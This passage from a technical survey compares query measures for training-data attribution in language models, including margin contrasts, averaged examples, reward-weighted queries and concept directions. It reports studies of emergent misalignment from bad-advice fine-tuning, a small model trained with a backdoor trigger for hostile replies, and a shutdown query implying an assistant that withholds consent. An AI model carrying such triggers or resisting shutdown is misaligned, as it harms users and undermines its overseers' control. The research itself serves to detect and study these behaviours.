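If both answers are single tokens with probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, then $\sigma(m)=p^+/(p^++p^-)$. This is the probability of the right token given that the model must choose one of the two, so the loss is the cross-entropy of a forced choice. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the chain rule gives

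$$\nabla\ell_{\text{pair}}=-\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m.$$

For a single pair, $\sigma(-m)$ is a positive number that multiplies every training text's score, so the loss ranks the texts in the same order as the margin. In the three-token model, the margin of c over b is −0.41 and $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.6. The scores become 3 for c, −2 for b and 0 for a.

The weight matters when we average over many pairs. It is 0.95 for a pair with a margin of −3, 0.5 for a margin of zero (no preference), and 0.0025 for a margin of 6, so a pair with a margin of zero counts about 200 times as much as one with a margin of 6. Dai and colleagues want this because they expect a change in the data to affect weak preferences more than firm ones. Averaging the plain margins is better for studying how a model learned the pairs it now gets right by a wide margin, since the logistic loss gives those pairs almost no weight.

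### Tracing errors in summaries

Earlier work used contrasts of this kind to explain which words of a prompt a model relies on. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) asked why a model had predicted one word instead of another. In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) applied a contrast to training data to find the examples that cause a model to make factual errors when it summarises articles.

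The usual approach was to find and delete the training examples that made an erroneous summary more likely. Ladhak and colleagues point out that this does not ensure that the correct summary becomes more likely than the erroneous one. With only two possible answers, lowering the probability of one raises that of the other, so comparing them changes little, but with generated text the probability can shift to many other outputs. Ladhak and colleagues therefore corrected each erroneous summary by hand, changing as little as possible, and looked for training examples that favoured the error over the correction.

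To test this, they planted errors in a dataset of news summaries. For instance, they changed "England" to "China" in the summary in half of the examples where both the article and its summary mentioned England. They did the same with three other pairs of places, and each kind of error affected between 0.35% and 1.2% of the data. Their method used five erroneous summaries of each kind as queries.

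The method also differs from an influence function in two ways. First, it trains one copy of the model for a few steps on the corrected summaries and another on the erroneous ones, then scores each training example by comparing its loss under the two copies rather than by multiplying gradients. Second, it trains a classifier on the highest- and lowest-scoring examples and uses the classifier to find more errors.

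Ladhak and colleagues measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve. A method scores 100 if it ranks every planted error above all other examples, and random guessing scores below 1 on average. Over the four kinds of error, their method averaged 93, BM25 averaged 13, and TracIn, which adds up plain dot products of gradients from several points in training, averaged 3. On the error that changed "London" to "Belfast", the full method scored 96. It scored 86 without the classifier and 18 without the contrast. Adding the contrast and the classifier to TracIn raised its score from 2 to 87.

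They also removed the highest-ranked examples from real datasets and retrained. In 18.1% of its summaries, a model trained on *New York Times* summaries named people who were not in the article. They used 20 of these incorrect summaries, paired with their corrections, as queries.

| Method | Summaries with invented people, 20,000 examples removed | 50,000 examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ladhak and colleagues | 11.9% | 5.2% |
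| BM25 | 16.0% | 14.8% |
| TracIn | 17.2% | 17.9% |

Removing the roughly 23,000 examples that an automatic check flagged for the same fault reduced the rate to 7.1%. These retraining tests show that the method works as a whole, but they did not isolate the effect of the contrast. The evidence for the contrast comes from the planted errors, where the right and wrong summaries differed only in a place name and the training data contained hundreds of copies of that exact mistake.

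### Removing the evidence for a grammatical rule

BLiMP provides thousands of ready-made contrasts for testing English grammar. Each is a pair of sentences in which a small change makes one ungrammatical. Dai and colleagues used BLiMP to study how models learn rules from text that does not directly illustrate them.

Dai and colleagues trained five models with 67 million parameters each on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they ranked the training sentences by their influence on the logistic margin loss, averaged over several hundred pairs. They used hand-written rules to exclude sentences containing the phenomenon itself from the ranking. They then removed the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained each model from the same starting parameters with the data in the same order. They tested the retrained models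 on pairs not used for the ranking.

For every phenomenon and all five models, removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra drop in accuracy ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The table shows average accuracy for five of the phenomena, with an example of each.

| Test pair | Nothing removed | Random | BM25 | Influence on the margin |
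|---|---|---|---|---|
| This goose isn't / weren't bothering Edward | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| Craig explored that grocery store / stores | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer / suffers | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

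Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the other phenomena by a median of only 0.3 points. If the ranking had mostly selected text that improves a model's English in general, the drop would have been more widespread.

The selected sentences shared little vocabulary with the test pairs but often shared some of their structure. They met the structural conditions in the hand-written rules at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences. For example, one pair concerns whom "her" can refer to after "Carla had explained that Samuel has discussed", and in one sentence selected for it, Louise assumes something about Warren and "confronts him". Some selections were more direct than intended. One contained "those products", which illustrates agreement between "those" and a plural noun, but the rules missed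 it because "products" was not on their list of nouns.

For the five phenomena that appeared directly in enough sentences, Dai and colleagues removed 60,000 of those sentences instead. This did less damage than removing the indirect sentences in all five cases. But the comparison favours the indirect sentences, because they were chosen by rank and the direct ones at random.

The largest drops are harder to interpret. A model that had only forgotten the rule would guess and be right about half the time, but accuracy on the pairs about Karen fell to 6.3%, so the retrained models consistently preferred the wrong sentence. This is probably because the ranking is signed. Removing the text that most favours the right sentence leaves the text that favours the wrong one, which can reverse a weak preference. Drops were generally larger for phenomena that the original models had learned poorly, and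 Dai and colleagues acknowledge that removing text for these phenomena may only shift preferences tied to BLiMP's sentence templates. The fall from 94.2% to 85.6% for "that grocery store" is therefore better evidence that the method found how the model learned a rule.

Dai and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the log-likelihood of the grammatical sentence alone, so their results do not show how much the contrast contributed.

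### When the contrast changes the ranking

Sindlinger and colleagues compared the two rankings, but judged them by what the top-ranked sentences contained, without removing those sentences and retraining. They trained pairs of GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, one on the full corpus and the other on the corpus without the sentences that had a certain property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun. They then kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the missing sentences probably explain the different results on those queries.

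The table gives the share of the top ten training sentences, ranked by the contrast, that had the property. The grammar figures come from K-FAC, the best of the three gradient methods for grammar, and the figure for facts is the highest from any of the three.

| Property | Example of a pair | Top ten with the property | Contrast compared with the right sentence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier after "there" | There are few / all cars | 86% | similar |
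| Question word next to its noun | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 50% | similar |
| Negative polarity item | I'm not playing / I'm playing anymore | 51% | much better |
| Reflexive pronoun | The boy hurt himself / herself | 30% | much better |
| Fact | Paris is in France / Germany | 35% | similar |

A negative polarity item is a word such as "anymore" or "ever" that normally needs a negation or a question around it. For these words and for reflexives, only the difference between the scores of the two paired sentences reliably identified the relevant text.

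The pattern makes sense if the contrast helps most when the property is a small part of the sentence. "There are few cars" is almost entirely the construction being tested, so its gradient already points towards similar constructions. In "The boy hurt himself", most of the words have nothing to do with the choice of pronoun. For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues point out that each wrong answer is only one of many candidates and no particular text supports it, so subtracting its score changes little.

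Their normalisation may also have weakened the contrast. They scale each query gradient to length 1 before subtracting, so if the two gradients originally had different lengths, the part they share no longer cancels completely. Dai and colleagues divide only by a property of the training sentence, so the shared part still cancels.

A sentence without the property can still be relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the other top-ranked sentences for grammar contained part of the construction, such as a negation without a polarity item. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model with "The boy hurt himself", because "his" also has to match "boy". A figure of 30% therefore understates how often the method found useful text.

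The results for facts are less encouraging. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences found by K-FAC named only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and only 19% named both. Some of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to normalisation favouring very short texts.

Comparing a right answer with a wrong one cannot remove the effect of a text that makes "France" more likely in every context. Such a text raises the margin of "France" over "Germany" after "Paris is in", even if the model learns nothing about Paris. Subtracting the same margin after "Berlin is in" could help. A general preference for "France" would largely cancel, leaving mainly the association between each city and its country.

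A contrast can also remove useful words from a BM25 query. When the query is the difference between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the shared words drop out, including "Paris", and BM25 searches only for "France". BM25 found facts much better when the query was the correct sentence alone. On reflexives, however, BM25 was perfect with the contrast, because the filter defined the property by the same pronouns that differ between the two sentences.

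### Choosing the wrong answer

The result depends on which wrong answer the person writing the query chooses. Yin and Neubig give the example of a model that completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An explanation of "barking" alone usually gives most weight to "from", the word just before it. When they asked why the model chose "barking" over "crying", the important word was "dog", and when the alternative was "walking", it was "stop". These explanations are about words in the prompt, but the influence of training data also depends on the wrong answer, as the columns for c over b and c over a in the three-token table show.

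An unsuitable wrong answer can reverse the result of an experiment. Some of BLiMP's pairs for negative polarity items compare "Many skateboards also roll" with "Many skateboards ever roll". Sindlinger and colleagues trained their filtered models on data without the word "ever", so the models gave the second sentence a very low probability and passed the test without having learned the rule. Across BLiMP's full set of these pairs, one filtered model scored 63%, while the model trained on the full data scored 47%. Sindlinger and colleagues switched to a different set of pairs.

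Answer length can also distort the comparison, because a sum of log probabilities tends to favour the answer with fewer tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues' tokenizer splits "himself" into two tokens but keeps the other reflexives whole. When they chose the reflexive queries by average log probability per token instead of the sum, the share of relevant sentences in the top ten rose from 30% to 46%. For negative polarity items, the same change reduced the share from 51% to 28%, although only 8 queries remained. The safest wrong answer has the same number of tokens as the right one and differs from it only in what is being tested.

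It is easy to write right and wrong answers that differ only in the point being tested when that point is a pronoun or a capital city, but harder for a long reply. For the shutdown query, the natural alternative is a reply in which the assistant consents. If we write that reply from scratch, it will differ in tone and vocabulary as well as in the decision, and the margin will measure all of these differences. Editing the original reply as little as possible, as Ladhak and colleagues did with summaries, keeps more of the wording the same. But there may be several ways to edit it, and the margin will measure something slightly different for each.

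Another approach is to let the model write the alternatives. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied models that become harmful in general after fine-tuning on bad advice in one field. They drew ten completions for each test prompt and had another model score them for harmfulness. The query measure is in effect

$$f(\theta)=\sum_k (r_k-\bar r)\,\log p(y_k\mid x;\theta),$$

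where $r_k$ is the score of completion $y_k$, with higher meaning more harmful, and $\bar r$ is the average for that prompt. The weights add up to zero, so anything that contributes equally to the gradients of all ten completions, such as writing in English, cancels. With only two completions, this is the margin multiplied by half the difference between their scores.

Paulo and colleagues tested the ranking by retraining on data in which every example was bad career advice. A model trained on all of it gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, and removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed that. Removing the 20% with the most influence lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the least influence raised it to almost 55%. They retrained 12 times for each selection, with different starting parameters and data orders. Since every example was harmful, the ranking must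 have captured more than the difference between good and bad advice. Like Dai and colleagues, they did not compare their query with one that lacked the contrast.

A looser contrast compares two sets of texts instead of two answers to the same prompt. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a method for making models less toxic, subtracts the average gradient of a set of harmless texts from that of a set of toxic ones. The aim is to remove the influence of punctuation and common words such as "the", which appear in both sets. But if the toxic texts are mostly about politics and the harmless ones about cooking, the difference will reflect topic as well as toxicity.

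### One wrong answer or all of them

Log-odds compare the right token with all the others at once, so nobody has to choose a wrong answer. For a single token $c$, with $s_k$ the logit of token $k$, their gradient is

$$\nabla\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}=\sum_{k\neq c}\frac{p_k}{1-p_c}\,\nabla(s_c-s_k).$$

Each $s_c-s_k$ is the margin of $c$ over one other token. A training text's score on the log-odds is therefore a weighted average of its scores on all the margins, in which the most likely alternatives get the largest weights. In the three-token model, the weights for the query c are 0.625 for a and 0.375 for b. An extra a scores 0.625 × (−2) = −1.25, and an extra b scores 0.375 × (−3.33) = −1.25, as in the previous section.

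This average is convenient when the alternatives are all of the same kind, such as the letters in a multiple-choice test, but in ordinary text they usually aren't. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6, "the" 0.2, "a" 0.12 and "Sydney" 0.04. "Sydney" then gets a tenth of the weight in the log-odds, while "the" and "a" together get 80%. The score would mostly show which texts teach the model to name the city at once instead of starting a description, whereas the margin over "Sydney" would show which ones teach it the right city.

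Like the log-odds, the margin has a gradient that does not vanish when the model is confident. At the token where the two answers differ, its gradient with respect to the logits is 1 for the right token, −1 for the wrong one and 0 for all others, whatever their probabilities. The logistic margin loss scales the size of this gradient by $\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, but this changes only how much each pair counts relative to the others.

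For whole sentences, the margin has the further advantage that it still removes what the right and wrong sentences share, provided that someone can write the wrong one. The log-odds don't remove it, because the log-odds of a long completion are practically its log-likelihood.

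## Can the query be a behaviour or a concept instead of a fixed text?

A single flattering reply, such as praise for a bad poem or agreement with a wrong date, is a poor query for flattery because much of its gradient concerns poems or dates. Kowal and colleagues give an example from a model they had fine-tuned partly on biased opinions. In response to a prompt about revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free-speech law. When they used this reply as the query, the most influential groups of training data concerned topics such as legal terms, tax relief and cookery.

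Using a single text as the query also makes other instances of the same behaviour count as competitors. Suppose the behaviour in the three-token model is writing b or c instead of a, and the query is c. An extra b raises the behaviour's probability from 500/1,000 to 501/1,001, which is a score of 1 on the log of that probability. But it scores −1 on $\log p$ for c, which wrongly suggests that it discourages the behaviour.

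### Averaging over many examples

The simplest remedy is to collect $n$ examples of the behaviour and average their log-likelihoods:

$$f(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p(y_k\mid x_k;\theta).$$

With b and c as the two examples, an extra b scores (2.33 − 1)/2 = 0.67, an extra c scores 1.5 and an extra a scores −1, so all three signs are now right. As with the margin, the only extra computation is for the additional query gradients.

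Averaging gradients reduces the part that is specific to each example. Suppose every example's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 5, and the individual parts point in unrelated directions. A single gradient then has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the shared part. In an average of 100 gradients, the individual parts average to a length of about 0.5, and the similarity rises to 0.89.

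Averaging the examples' gradients keeps everything the examples share, including their language, length and layout. Since format can dominate these gradients, averaging may strengthen the format signal instead of the behaviour. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a gradient search for data resembling harmful examples returned lists, bullet points and maths questions. Varying the format across the examples helps. So does using a margin, which subtracts the gradients of matched replies that lack the behaviour.

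Equal weights are not quite right either. If $S$ is the set of all replies that show the behaviour, the gradient of the log of its total probability is

$$\nabla\log p(S)=\sum_{y\in S}\frac{p(y)}{p(S)}\,\nabla\log p(y).$$

Each reply has a weight proportional to how likely the model is to write it. In the three-token model, the weights are 0.6 for b and 0.4 for c, so an extra b and an extra c each score 1, the same as with counting. Sampling replies from the model and keeping the ones that show the behaviour produces these weights automatically, whereas an investigator may write replies that the model would never give.

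Kowal and colleagues do something similar for their standard influence scores. They sample replies from the fine-tuned model, have another language model rate how strongly each reply shows a trait, and average the gradients of the top few. Using five replies instead of one made little difference, although averaging five gradients shrinks the parts specific to each reply by a factor of only 2.2.

### Scoring the model's own replies

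Instead of keeping some replies and discarding the rest, we can give every reply a score $r(y)$, called a reward, and measure its average over what the model writes:

$$f(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)]=\sum_y p(y\mid x;\theta)\,r(y).$$

The reward can be a judge's mark out of 100, or 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no derivative, because only the probabilities depend on the parameters. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$,

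$$\nabla f=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla p(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[r(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)\right].$$

To estimate this gradient, we sample replies, score each one, and average the gradients of their log probabilities, weighted by the scores. This lets us use the probability of a refusal as a query measure, even though computing it exactly is impractical.

In the three-token model with a reward of 1 for c and 0 otherwise, $f$ is the probability of c. The scores are 0.2 times those for $\log p$, which gives 0.8 for an extra c and −0.2 for an extra a or b. This is consistent with counting, where an extra c raises the probability by 0.00080 and an extra a lowers it by 0.00020.

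If every reply earns the same reward, the gradient is zero, because the replies' probabilities always add up to 1 and so their gradients add up to zero. Subtracting a constant from all the rewards therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but it can make the estimate less noisy. When we estimate the score of an extra c from one sampled token, the standard deviation is 1.6 with the raw reward and 1.2 after subtracting the average reward of 0.2.

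Paulo and colleagues made an estimate of this kind when they contrasted ten scored completions, as described in the previous section. They replaced the inverse Hessian with cosine similarity between gradients, so their retraining experiments support the reward-based query but do not test the full influence formula.

Rare behaviours are hard to measure this way. If a model flatters in 1% of its replies, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no flattery. With a yes-or-no reward, every training text then scores zero. A graded reward helps because it also distinguishes among the milder replies. The judge's mistakes also affect the scores. If the judge tends to rate long replies as more flattering, training texts that make the model write longer replies will rank highly.

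### Influence on rewards

The most detailed retraining evidence for this measure comes from robotics. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) studied robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. The training loss measures how closely the robot copies the demonstrations, while the query measure is the robot's expected return, with 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. They proved that a demonstration's influence on the expected return is the sum of its influences on the robot's actions, each weighted by the outcome of the attempt.

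In one task, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf. Training demonstrations with a white background usually showed a horizontal pull, so the robot often pulled horizontally when the background was white, even if another book was stacked on top. It succeeded in 44% of trials. After retraining on the demonstrations that CUPID selected, it succeeded in 84%, though each figure comes from only 25 trials.

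Another result is harder to reconcile with the derivation. Agia and colleagues studied a robot that had learned to tuck a bin under a receptacle by either sliding it or picking it up, with sliding twice as common in the data. When they changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked, the robot failed every time, so every return was −1. A constant return should give an expected gradient of zero, yet retraining on the selected demonstrations raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%.

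The estimate probably differed from zero because 25 attempts do not average out exactly, and because the robot's controller is a diffusion model, which has no simple log probability and needs a substitute for it. In effect, the method penalised the demonstrations that best explained what the robot had done. This worked because the data also contained a better strategy, but penalising those demonstrations is not the same as measuring their influence on success.

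In simulation, the ranking of demonstrations settled after only 25 to 50 attempts on two tasks and 50 to 100 on a third. Choosing data requires just a rough ranking of the demonstrations, which takes fewer attempts than scoring them accurately.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for its own outputs, changes the training side of the formula as well. In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models with up to 7 billion parameters, which earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer to a maths problem. They measured the influence of a training problem on a test problem as the inner product of the two problems' expected-reward gradients, with no inverse Hessian.

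Generating a batch of replies took 320 seconds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while computing and applying the gradients took 36 seconds. Zhu and colleagues therefore reused replies generated before reinforcement learning began and corrected for how the model's probabilities had changed since. They trained on the top-ranked 10% of problems at each stage, which sped up training by a factor of 2.66, measured in steps. After 1,000 steps, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, was 81.4%, compared with 79.3% for training on all the data. On the harder MATH set, it was 59.2%, compared with 59.5% for all the data.

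Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, filtered replies instead of problems. While training a 2.7-billion-parameter model to be less toxic, they scored each reply by the dot product of its gradient with the gradient of a stand-in for expected reward, and dropped replies with negative scores. This removed about half of the replies in each round and cut the total running time to about a quarter. They acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, because the scores cover only one round, while removing a reply changes the model and therefore the replies it writes in later rounds.

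In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) define the missing counterfactual as removing one sample from one update, then replaying the rest of training with new samples from the changed model. They estimate its effect by tracking the resulting shift through each later update, as in unrolled differentiation, and adding a term for the change in the data. They tested the estimate on two simulated walking robots over two rounds of training. Its rank correlations with retraining (datamodelling scores) were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a plain dot product. Leaving out the term for changed data made almost no difference, but such changes had little time to build up over two rounds.

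### An activation along a concept direction

The query can also be a measurement inside the model. Each layer represents the text as a vector of activations, and some directions in the space of these vectors correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. A common way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activation on ordinary replies from the average on replies that show the trait. Another is to use a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into more interpretable parts.

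Kowal and colleagues take the activation along such a direction as the query measure and call the result Concept Influence. If $a_\ell(x;\theta)$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ for text $x$, and $v$ is the direction, then

$$f(\theta)=v^\top a_\ell(x;\theta),\qquad \text{score}=-\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m).$$

A positive score means that adding the training text strengthens the concept. Kowal and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which would reverse the ranking if taken literally.

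The measure still needs a text $x$, because the activation has to come from somewhere. Let $J_x$ be the derivatives of the activations on $x$ with respect to the parameters, and $J_m$ the same for the training text. The gradient of $f$ is then $J_x^\top v$, and four simplifications lead to much cheaper scores:

1. Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix gives $-v^\top J_xJ_m^\top\nabla_aL(z_m)$, where $\nabla_aL$ is the gradient with respect to the activations.
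2. Replacing $J_xJ_m^\top$ with the identity as well gives $-v^\top\nabla_aL(z_m)$. The query text has now dropped out.
3. Replacing $-\nabla_aL$ with the difference between the activations on the training reply and on the model's own reply to the same prompt gives a score called Projection Difference.
4. Leaving out the model's own reply gives Vector Filter, which is just the training reply's activation along $v$.

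Kowal and colleagues describe the scores that need less compute as first-order approximations, but there is no bound on the error from the second and third steps. The fourth step matters when the model already shows the trait. Suppose the training reply to one prompt has an activation of 3 along $v$, and the model's own reply would also have 3. For another prompt, the training reply has 2 and the model's own reply would have −1. Vector Filter ranks the first training reply higher, although it would teach the model little. Projection Difference subtracts the model's own value, so it scores the two training replies 0 and 3.

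The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 training examples, excluding the time to fit the inverse Hessian for the first two.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Standard influence | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Vector Filter | 57 |

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four fine-tuning datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and maths solutions with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, ranked the examples, removed the highest or lowest ranked ones, and retrained. A judge then scored the model's replies for "evil" from 0 to 100.

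For the evil trait, Concept Influence changed the score the most on all four datasets. Training on only the top-ranked 10–20% of examples could make the model more evil than training on everything. On insecure code, training on the full dataset produced a score near 1, while training on the selected examples produced a score about ten times as high. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, whose text has little to do with malice. For sycophancy, Projection Difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice.

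These results are good evidence that a concept can work as a query, though the test has two weaknesses. Half of each dataset was harmless, so a method could do well just by separating the two halves. The directions and the judge also came from the same earlier project on character traits, which may have favoured the methods that used the directions.

Changing the query measure also changed the ranking substantially. Scores from Concept Influence and standard influence correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. For the reply about revenge, Concept Influence ranked training data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest, not data about tax relief.

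The scores that take less compute did better on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning on all of its English conversations raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The difference between evil scores of 2.3 and 0.8 is small on a scale of 100.

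The choice of layer limits what the measure can detect. An activation at layer 20 depends only on parameters up to that layer, so its gradient with respect to later parameters is zero. With EK-FAC, which treats layers separately, a training text that acts only through later layers scores exactly zero. Kowal and colleagues used layer 20 of 28 in one model and layer 16 of 32 in another, which excluded the upper half of the second model. Grosse and colleagues found that influence on simple facts and memorised quotations was mostly in the upper layers, so a concept query could miss text whose influence comes from teaching the model stock phrases.

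The result also depends on how well the direction isolates the concept. If the flattering replies used to find it were more informal than the ordinary ones, the direction will partly measure informality. A strong activation doesn't guarantee that the model will act on the concept, so the judge's scores after retraining are important. Because $v$ stays fixed, the influence score doesn't account for how retraining might change the model's representation of the trait.

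The investigator does not always have to choose the concept in advance. In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues trained a model with 33 million parameters to give hostile replies whenever a trigger appeared. They compared the model's features before and after training and used the new ones as concepts. The best set ranked examples containing the trigger above the others with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

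### Sampling parameters instead of taking a query gradient

All the measures so far require a query gradient. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2025) avoids computing one by sampling many slightly different versions of the trained model. If the versions that do better on a training text also tend to do better on the query, giving that text more weight in training should improve the model's performance on the query.

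Let $\beta_i$ be the weight of training text $i$, normally 1, and draw parameters with probability proportional to $\exp(-\sum_i\beta_iL(z_i,\theta))$, so that versions with a lower training loss are more likely. Differentiating the average of the query measure with respect to one weight gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[f(\theta)]}{\partial\beta_m}=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(L(z_m,\theta),\,f(\theta)\big).$$

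When $f$ is a log-likelihood, the right-hand side is the covariance between the training text's loss and the query's loss. If the samples form a narrow bell curve around a minimum, their covariance matrix is $(NH)^{-1}$, and the covariance between the losses is the ordinary influence score divided by $N$. For the three-token model, sampling in proportion to fit gives a covariance of 0.00401 for c with itself and −0.00100 for a with c, compared with the 0.004 and −0.001 predicted from the ordinary scores.

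Sampling from the full distribution is impractical for a neural network, so Kreer and colleagues start at the trained parameters and take many noisy training steps. A penalty pulls the parameters back and acts like damping. Along the way, they record the loss on every training text and query, which requires running the model on these texts but not computing their gradients.

In principle, $f$ no longer has to be differentiable, so it could be a judge's score or a pass rate. Measuring either would require generating and judging new replies from every sampled model, and Kreer and colleagues tested only losses. Sampling also doesn't make every measure usable. In the three-token model, token a is still the most probable in practically every sampled version, so the covariance with "a is the most probable" is practically zero, just as the slope is.

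In retraining tests, the method matched EK-FAC on a small image classifier but did worse on a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters. Kreer and colleagues attribute the worse result to the difficulty of sampling from language models. The language model result matters more here, and they did no retraining on larger models.

EK-FAC was about five times faster than the sampling method on the image models. On the largest language models tested, the sampling method was about a hundred times faster, mainly because it doesn't need to fit an inverse Hessian. But that comparison involved only 400 training sequences and 18 queries. With 2,000 samples, the sampling method runs the model 2,000 times on every training sequence, while EK-FAC computes one gradient for each, which takes about as much compute as three runs. Searching ten million sequences would therefore take several hundred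 times as much compute with sampling as with EK-FAC.

Noise would be another problem in such a search. Even with 2,000 independent samples, the measured correlation between two unrelated losses typically differs from zero by about 0.02. Among ten million unrelated texts, the highest correlation would reach about 0.12 by chance. The method is better suited to detailed questions about a small amount of text, since one set of samples gives the influence of every token on every other. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, it linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three".

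### Information about the query

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, change what influence means. They score a set of training examples by how much more uncertain the model's output on the query would be without them:

$$\text{score}(S)=\mathcal{H}[f(x)\mid D\setminus S]-\mathcal{H}[f(x)\mid D].$$

Here $D$ is the training set, $S$ is the set withheld, and $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in nats. A trained network gives a single fixed output, so Tailor and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian model that treats the network as linear near its trained parameters. The score is half the natural log of the ratio of the variance with $S$ withheld to the variance with all of $D$. If withholding $S$ doubles the variance, the score is 0.35 nats.

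The method still needs the gradient of the query's output, but not of its loss, so it does not require a correct answer for the query. It also accounts for redundancy. When several training texts teach the same thing, withholding one of them loses little information, even though withholding all of them loses a lot. Ordinary influence scores do not capture this because the score for a group of texts is the sum of their individual scores.

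The main drawback of the score for questions about behaviour is that it has no sign. It depends on the square of the similarity between two gradients, so a text that teaches a model to flatter can score the same as one that teaches it not to. Someone deciding which texts to remove would need another method to tell them apart.

Tailor and colleagues added a small pattern to 1% of the training images and gave those images wrong labels. For test images with the same pattern, their method placed all 50 relevant training images in its top 50, while EK-FAC found about 6% of them. A much simpler method, comparing the network's activations, did almost as well as theirs, finding 98.5%.

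They also removed the top-ranked training examples for individual queries and retrained. On two image datasets, removing the examples their method ranked highest caused more errors than removing those EK-FAC ranked highest. On BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, EK-FAC did better for small removals, and the methods were about equal for larger ones. Every method could select only training examples with the same label as the query, which largely hides the missing sign.

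The method needs similar resources to other methods that store compressed training gradients. Tailor and colleagues did not test a model that generates text.
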